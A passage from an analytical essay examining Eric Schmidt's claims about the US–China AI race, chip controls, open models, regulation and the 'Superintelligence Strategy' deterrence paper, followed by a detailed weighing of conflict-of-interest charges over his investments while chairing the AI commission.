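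He has not said how the six-month figure was calculated, and in May he attributed it only to "the most recent analysis". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the same estimate at a Harvard forum in October 2026, covered in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Bajraktari, also speaking there, agreed that the United States led in the most advanced models but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". Sullivan's matching estimate gives the figure some support, but people in the same policy circles may be repeating one another.

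It is also unclear how much six months matters. In May 2026 Schmidt called it "a nanosecond", meaning that China had almost caught up. In his 2025 Expo speech he had imagined a rival six months behind who could never catch up, because progress would be so fast once AI passed a certain level. The two statements are compatible if AI has not yet reached that level, since a short lead would then matter little now but a great deal later. In December 2025 he predicted that AI would learn to improve itself within four years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). This argument is more precise than the commission's claim about first-mover advantages, but it depends on the prediction about self-improvement, and the six-month figure is not evidence for that prediction.

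His TIME essay is about a different kind of lead, in how widely each country uses AI. He warned that America might end up "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era". He wrote that China was aiming for 90% integration of AI across key sectors by 2030, and a poll by the public relations firm Edelman had found 60% of Chinese employees using AI at least weekly, compared with 37% of Americans.

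### Chip controls and Chinese open models

Schmidt strongly supported restricting China's access to advanced chips, but has gradually lost confidence in the policy. In November 2024 he said that software "leaks" but that controls on hardware had "worked for a while". In September 2025 he still argued that the controls had constrained China's pursuit of AGI, according to *'Major Geopolitical Issue'*. By May 2026 he thought the policy was "largely beginning to not work", because Chinese engineers were using new software techniques to get strong models out of weaker domestic chips.

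In that talk he recalled working on the commission with the first Trump administration and with Biden's to put "hardware controls for chips" in place. This makes the commission sound bolder than it was, since it had advised against sweeping controls on chips and had closed a year before the Biden administration imposed them.

Sullivan views the controls more favorably. He credited the American lead largely to chips, and said that China makes only about 4% as many as Nvidia. By his estimate, smuggling and remote access to foreign computers raise its effective share to nearly 40%. If he is right, the government could address much of the weakness by tightening enforcement, whereas no export rule can undo a software technique. Sullivan helped run the policy, so he has a reason to defend it. But Schmidt's evidence that China has good models does not show how good they would have been without the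 controls.

Schmidt worries that Chinese models are mostly open, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter them. He told the Expo audience that China was spreading this technology worldwide and that it was "largely uncontrolled and not controlled in any way by us". He warned that a lone terrorist could add harmful abilities to a model like DeepSeek V4, and the police would have no company to call. He also warned that because open models are cheap, most of the models in use worldwide could be Chinese and carry Chinese values. Bajraktari made the commercial version of this argument at Harvard, comparing the models to Chinese solar panels and drones, which had undercut foreign industries.

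Schmidt wants America to "reclaim open-source leadership", and he has praised open models from Google and Nvidia. American leadership would help the country's influence, but it would not reduce the danger from terrorists, who could alter an American open model as easily as a Chinese one. He has not said how he would weigh the loss of influence against that danger. His proposal makes sense only if he thinks losing influence is worse or expects dangerous models to spread anyway.

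### A competitor and not an enemy

According to the China Daily caption, Schmidt said in October 2026 that competition in AI was not zero-sum, that China was not America's enemy, and that the two countries should talk and cooperate. A state newspaper has reason to pick out such remarks, so the caption is weak evidence of what he emphasized. He had expressed similar views before. In 2017 he disliked the term "arms race", and in 2019 he reportedly told Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, that China was not an enemy. In a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he recommended "both selective decoupling and continued collaboration". China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025) reported that he also spoke at the opening of Shanghai's main AI conference in July 2025.

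His attitude to China has therefore changed much less than his estimate of the gap. That attitude is also consistent with the China framing, since a country can badly want to beat a competitor it does not consider an enemy. SCSP's staff sometimes take a harder line than its chair. Ylber Bajraktari, its vice president for policy, described an era "much more confrontational, rather than competitive" when he presented *Offset X Evolved*.

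### What Schmidt would and would not regulate

In December 2021 Schmidt reportedly favored waiting "until something bad happens" before regulating AI, and SCSP reportedly dismissed regulation as "virtue signaling" in a post. The case for waiting is reasonable because lawmakers who do not know how a technology will fail may write rules against the wrong failures. But waiting works best for harms that start small and can be repaired, and it works badly if a terrorist has an altered model, because the first bad event might be a catastrophe.

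Elon Musk and others proposed in an open letter a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. In April 2023 Schmidt rejected the idea "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). His own estimates of the lead over China have since made this objection stronger. A six-month pause would have used up only part of a lead of a year or two, but it would now use up the whole lead if China kept going. The objection does not apply to a pause that both countries observe, and it counts against safety tests or audits only to the extent that they cause real delay. At the 2026 Harvard forum Sullivan argued that guardrails could eventually speed up innovation, partly because Americans have grown distrustful of AI.

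Schmidt has supported limits of several kinds:

- The commission he chaired proposed risk assessments and independent audits for government AI.
- In November 2024 he wanted the United States and China to agree not to let AI launch attacks by itself.
- In December 2025 he warned of the need for limits on AI that learns on its own.
- In May 2026 he said that he strongly supported American rules on human oversight of weapons and had helped write them, according to CEOInterviews' *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026).

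Most of these would bind governments and armies. Schmidt has been much less willing to slow American companies. In TIME he blamed Europe's "regulatory morass" for stifling its progress, although his complaint was about uneven enforcement and exceptions. The limit on self-improving AI could be an important exception, since American companies are the most likely to build such systems, but that would depend on who set the limit and whether it was binding.

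### "Superintelligence Strategy"

Schmidt's most detailed argument against an unrestrained race is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he published in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. A congressional commission had recently called for a program to develop superhuman AI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The three objected that such a program assumes rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*).

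*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence instead. A country that built superintelligence first might dominate all others permanently, or lose control of it and kill everyone. Its rivals could accept neither outcome, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded. In his 2025 Expo speech, Schmidt extended this to bombing data centers. If every government expects "preventive sabotage by rivals", none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Goldman traces the idea to a book Schmidt wrote with Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher in 2021, but the paper presents it as new.

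The paper keeps the commission's premise that being first could bring an enormous advantage, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about trying to get there alone. Competition remains one of the three parts of its strategy, alongside deterrence and keeping dangerous AI away from others. The paper fits awkwardly with Schmidt's view that China is pursuing wide use of AI rather than AGI. If he is right, the most likely target of sabotage is an American project, and the paper's warning applies mainly to Washington.

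The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a country has to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds, so each side must know roughly how close the other is. A government that guesses wrong might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. At the 2026 Expo, the moderator raised this problem, recalling the Cold War's missile gap and asking what happens to deterrence when nobody can count the other side's AI. Schmidt answered by describing recent progress in AI and the need for military training data. He later admitted that an agreement on limits would have a similar weakness, since either side could gain by secretly breaking it. He said governments did not yet have a language for handling this and welcomed the Trump administration's interest in starting to work on it.

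## Schmidt's investments and the charge of conflict of interest

While Schmidt was urging the government to spend more on AI and compete harder with China, he owned billions of dollars of shares in Google's parent company and invested in AI start-ups. He also controlled a foundation with money in a Chinese-run investment fund. His critics call this a conflict of interest, and in the ordinary sense they are right, because his advice could help or hurt his holdings. But they often move from this to more serious charges, such as that he hid his investments, that he broke ethics rules, or that the investments changed his advice. Each charge needs its own evidence, because an adviser can have a financial stake, report it properly, obey the law and give the same advice he would have given without the stake.

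### What the law asked of him

As chairman, Schmidt was a special government employee, meaning he served temporarily or part-time and could keep outside interests. In a letter to the defense secretary, the Office of Senator Warren (2022) summarized the rules for such advisers. They must report their financial interests and sign a statement disqualifying themselves from "particular matters" that could affect those interests. Those who take part in such a matter risk up to five years in prison or a civil penalty of up to $110,107 per offense. The rules also cover the interests of a spouse and of any organization the adviser helps to run.

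The ban covers only "particular matters", which federal ethics regulations define as decisions that focus on specific people or on one well-defined group, such as a contract or a rule for a single industry. Broad policies that affect a large and varied group are not included. The commission awarded no contracts, and many of its recommendations were broad. Doubling research spending, for example, would have sent money to many kinds of institution, so Schmidt could probably recommend it lawfully while owning shares in AI companies. The proposed tax credit for chip factories was closer to a particular matter because it would have gone to one industry. An agency can also waive the ban for a member of an advisory committee if it decides that its need for the member's services outweighs the conflict.

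Senior full-time officials file public financial reports. A special government employee generally files a confidential one if the government expects him to work no more than 60 days a year. Schmidt's report ran to 38 pages, while such forms are usually no longer than a dozen, according to EPIC (2021). EPIC had requested every member's disclosure and learned the form's length from the commission's release of 30 November 2020. In the accompanying letter, the commission said it was withholding 155 pages in full (NSCAI, 2020). According to *Playing Both Sides*, an EPIC analysis, Schmidt's entire form stayed secret (Winters, 2022).

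The complaint that Schmidt failed to disclose his investments is therefore only partly right. He filed a form that ethics officials could read but the public could not, even though the public had to decide how far to trust the commission's advice. A long form shows that he had many interests to report, not that he committed a violation.

### The American investments

CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt had personally invested in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI in software for freight shippers. Senator Warren acknowledged that he had disclosed the stake to the government, though nobody had publicly connected it with his advisory work until then. Freight software also has little to do with most of what the commission recommended, so the objection to Beacon is little more than that the public did not know about the stake.

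Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, invested in two defense contractors. The Air Force selected one, Rebellion Defense, for contracts worth up to $950 million to help build a battle-management system. The other, Duality Technologies, won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, while Schmidt chaired the commission. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the commission's recommendations could direct public money to Schmidt and his business partners, who had put more than $2 billion into AI companies.

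The $2 billion includes his partners' money, and the $950 million is the most the Air Force might spend, not an investor's profit. It is also unclear whether Schmidt, the venture firm or both invested in Rebellion. Warren treated it as the firm's investment, while Winters called Schmidt himself an early and substantial investor. The difference matters for judging his conduct because a person chooses his direct investments but may share in a fund's profits without having picked the companies.

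Warren did not show that Schmidt or the commission had any part in awarding these contracts. She asked the Pentagon whether it knew about Innovation Endeavors' holdings in contractors, whether anyone had advised Schmidt to sell his Beacon stake or step aside, and whether he had received a waiver. She called the conflict of interest "clear", but she mainly suspected that the Pentagon may not have enforced the rules.

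Schmidt's largest known stake in AI, his Alphabet shares, was much older than any of these. *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022) put the shares at about $5.3 billion, roughly a quarter of his estimated fortune. He also had a position at the company during the first part of the commission's work. In May 2019 his staff still signed emails from the office of "Eric Schmidt, Technical Advisor, Alphabet Inc." (Schmidt and Bajraktari, 2019).

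Google had already been the subject of a complaint when Schmidt led the Defense Innovation Board. Roma Laster, the official who policed conflicts of interest there, said Schmidt had asked a briefer which company provided the cloud service for a project. When told it was Amazon, he reportedly asked whether they had considered another provider. Laster worried that he was hinting at Google. It could equally have been an ordinary question from someone who knew the industry. Northrop found no evidence that Google got preferential treatment in contracts because of him.

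### Who stepped aside

When the commission approved its final report in March 2021, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft abstained from chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest, VentureBeat reported. Those chapters covered the Pentagon's digital infrastructure and public funding for AI research and computing, and cloud companies had a good deal to gain from both. When Defense One (2021) asked about corporate bias, Horvitz mentioned his abstention and added that the commission had consulted academics and civil society groups.

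VentureBeat reported no abstention by Schmidt. Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020) reports that he presided over the first public meeting, in July 2020, where the members unanimously approved all 35 recommendations. He may have recused himself from a matter in a closed meeting, so press reports cannot settle whether he ever did so.

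The comparison with Moore is still awkward for Schmidt. Moore was head of AI at Google's cloud business, which stood to compete for government contracts, while Schmidt had left Alphabet by 2021 and one more contract would hardly have moved its share price. But the law covers shares as well as salaries. If the two chapters were particular matters, Schmidt needed a waiver or some other exemption to vote on them. If they were not, Moore and Horvitz did more than the law required, and their chairman could easily have done the same.

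Schmidt's defenders can reply that Congress wanted people from industry, and NSCAI's list of members supports them. According to the list, the Republican Devin Nunes nominated Safra Catz of Oracle and the Democrat Adam Smith nominated Horvitz. A commission without such people would have had fewer conflicts of interest but known less about AI. This is a good reason to have them as members, but it does not mean they should vote on everything.

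Warren's proposed Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act would make agencies publish ethics and recusal information for members of advisory committees, and would hold special government employees to the same ethics laws as other federal employees. The first change is easier to defend, because a published list of recusals would have shown the public whether Schmidt stepped aside from anything, without exposing 38 pages of his finances.

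### The Hillhouse fund

In April 2024 *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, a report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, used tax filings to show that the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the foundation behind SCSP, had invested nearly $17 million in the fund Gaoling Feeder in 2019. Gaoling passes its investors' money to a larger fund run by Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. In 2021 the commission's final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" and cited it as an example of the competition the West faced.

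The watchdog listed Alibaba, Baidu and Tuya, which makes internet-connected devices, among the larger fund's investments. A Hillhouse spokesperson told Quartz that the portfolio contained "no Chinese AI companies". When Quartz asked about the portfolio at the time of Schmidt's investment, the spokesperson eventually made a narrower denial, saying that the fund had never held any "pure AI companies". Alibaba and Baidu develop AI but make most of their money in other ways, so both sides could be right about the holdings.

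The most damaging example is Yitu, whose facial recognition technology Chinese police use. Hillhouse led a $55 million investment round in Yitu, but the Tech Transparency Project did not show that any of the foundation's money went to the company.

Bloomberg reported in 2023 that another Schmidt foundation held shares in Tencent and Alibaba. Schmidt's spokesperson replied that a third-party manager had made the investment decisions. If so, the shares are poor evidence of what Schmidt himself wanted. The reply was not about the Gaoling investment, and Schmidt had not responded to questions about it when Quartz published its story.

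The watchdog also argued that SCSP "may be indirectly funded by the very Chinese AI companies" it calls a threat. This stretches the word "funded". The foundation paid money into Gaoling and would gain only if the investment made a profit. It may not have, since the watchdog's figures put the holding at a little over $16 million in the latest filing, though the fund could have paid out money before then. Even a 10% annual return would have brought in only about $1.7 million. That would be useful to a think tank of SCSP's size, but the foundation also has Schmidt's fortune behind it. How much the holding matters depends on the foundation's total assets, which the watchdog did not give. Owning part of a fund also gives the companies in it no say over what SCSP publishes.

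Someone can consistently warn about Chinese AI and invest in it, because expecting Chinese technology companies to succeed is a reason to do both. The investment is still embarrassing, because Schmidt was asking other Americans to treat China's progress as a danger while a foundation he controlled could profit from it.

### The Beijing trip

In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's private philanthropic organization, emailed the commission's director of research and analysis about a trip to China that November. The employee asked about possible AI meetings for Schmidt "in a personal capacity" and copied in Ylli Bajraktari, who ran the commission's staff. The director replied the same day, "happy to help out". The employee then assigned several tasks, including preparing a "one pager on interesting companies in Beijing" and following up with "past government contacts". The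 Tech Transparency Project obtained the emails through a FOIA request.

Justice Department guidance bars special government employees from asking subordinates to spend official time on anything except official duties, and from using public office for private gain. Of the evidence about Schmidt, these emails come closest to showing that a rule was broken, because his own organization described the meetings as personal when it asked government employees for help.

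They are still not proof. The released copies do not show who received the tasks, which may have gone to Schmidt's private staff. They also do not show what the commission's employees recommended, how long they spent on it, or whether Schmidt knew about the request. He could also argue that, as chairman of a commission studying Chinese AI, he had an official reason to meet people who worked in it, although the word "personal" in the email weakens that defense.

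Schmidt flew to China on 19 November, two weeks after the commission's interim report warned of strategic competition with China. He had dinner with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China whose firm invests in Chinese AI, and appeared at a discussion with Neil Shen, the founding partner of Sequoia Capital China. He also met Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister. He returned on 24 November, two days later than the commission's staff expected. His full schedule has never been made public.

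A House committee announced an investigation of Shen's firm in 2023, more than three years after the meeting, so it is little evidence of Schmidt's judgment in 2019. The watchdog did not report that any investment resulted from the trip. Without such an investment, the charge that he used his office for private gain is much weaker than the charge that his organization took up public employees' time.

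### Paying for government staff

A related concern about Schmidt's charities arose in 2022. Winters, drawing on Politico's reporting, said that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the White House science office, where he later became chief of staff. Other officials there had similar arrangements. The office's lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

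The worry here is more about influence than profit. Officials who owe their jobs to a donor may be slow to question his views, even if he never asks them for anything. But government often cannot match technology salaries, and a charity that pays the difference may help it hire people it otherwise could not. When Northrop asked about conflicts of interest, Schmidt's spokesperson told her that his charitable work was non-partisan and complied with "all applicable legal and ethical requirements". The reply she quoted did not mention his investments.

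### From a stake to a motive

The charge that money shaped Schmidt's advice is the hardest to prove. *Tech Transparency Project Uncovers New Ties Between Eric Schmidt and Chinese AI*, a press release from the watchdog Campaign for Accountability, cautiously said that the findings raised questions about his "motivations and business interests". The usual argument is that alarm about China brings public money to American AI companies, and Schmidt owned parts of several.

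Schmidt's emails only modestly support this argument. In May 2019 he suggested that the commission offer "a strong statement of support" for a Senate bill that would spend $2.2 billion on AI over five years. But $2 billion of that would have gone to universities and national laboratories, according to the summary in Schmidt and Bajraktari's emails. Companies would have gained mainly indirectly, through better-trained graduates or sales of computing power.

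A financial motive is more plausible in the case of antitrust. In September 2020, as lawmakers considered whether to break up the largest technology companies, Congressman Will Hurd said that a breakup was not how America would "out-compete China". Schmidt echoed him, according to Fortune (2020). A breakup could have affected the value of Schmidt's Alphabet shares far more than any research grant, so the argument about China served his financial interest quite directly, though he may well have believed it too. The commission he chaired also worried about consolidation in the AI industry and wanted public computing resources for researchers, which a chairman intent on protecting Google would not obviously choose.

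His private comments on a commission draft in August 2019 also count against the idea that he was manufacturing alarm. In an email exchange between Bajraktari and Schmidt (2019), he rejected a suggestion that the United States was not leading in genomics, doubted that commercial work was crowding out basic research, and argued that the benefits of admitting foreign students outweighed the risk of knowledge leaking to China. He wrote this four months before the court ruled that the commission's records were open to FOIA requests, so he had little reason to be writing for an audience. But in the same email he also said he expected some of the most innovative uses of AI to appear first in China because it had fewer regulations, a point that suited technology companies.

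Schmidt warned about China's AI in 2017, before Congress created the commission, so the investments he made as chairman cannot have been the original cause of his views. But he was already executive chairman of Alphabet and owned shares in it, so the timing does not rule out a financial motive. Those shares are a poor explanation for a change of mind, though, because he also had a large stake in Google in 2010, when he wanted it to stay in China.

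Other people without Schmidt's investments reached the same view. In April 2019, when the commission had held only one full meeting, Senator Chuck Schumer sent him a draft bill to spend $100 billion on key technologies. The draft described a race whose winner would be "the superpower of the future". Schmidt asked the commission's staff to prepare a response and wanted to help Schumer with "priorities". The exchange shows how much access Schmidt had, but Schumer did not need him to come up with the China framing.

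The Chinese investments gave Schmidt a reason to argue for leniency, because the chip equipment controls that the commission urged could have hurt Chinese technology companies in which his foundation had a stake. Critics who say that he exaggerated the threat for profit therefore cannot easily cite the Hillhouse money as evidence. The Alphabet shares were worth about 300 times as much as the Gaoling investment, so if any holding influenced him, it was probably Alphabet.

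The evidence of motive would be stronger if a record showed Schmidt pressing for a recommendation that favored one of his companies despite objections from other members or staff. The released emails do not show this, but the commission redacted passages where he gave his opinions. In June 2019, Robert Work asked him what he thought of a paper on the geopolitics of computer hardware. Schmidt replied with an analysis in three lettered points, all of which the commission blacked out.
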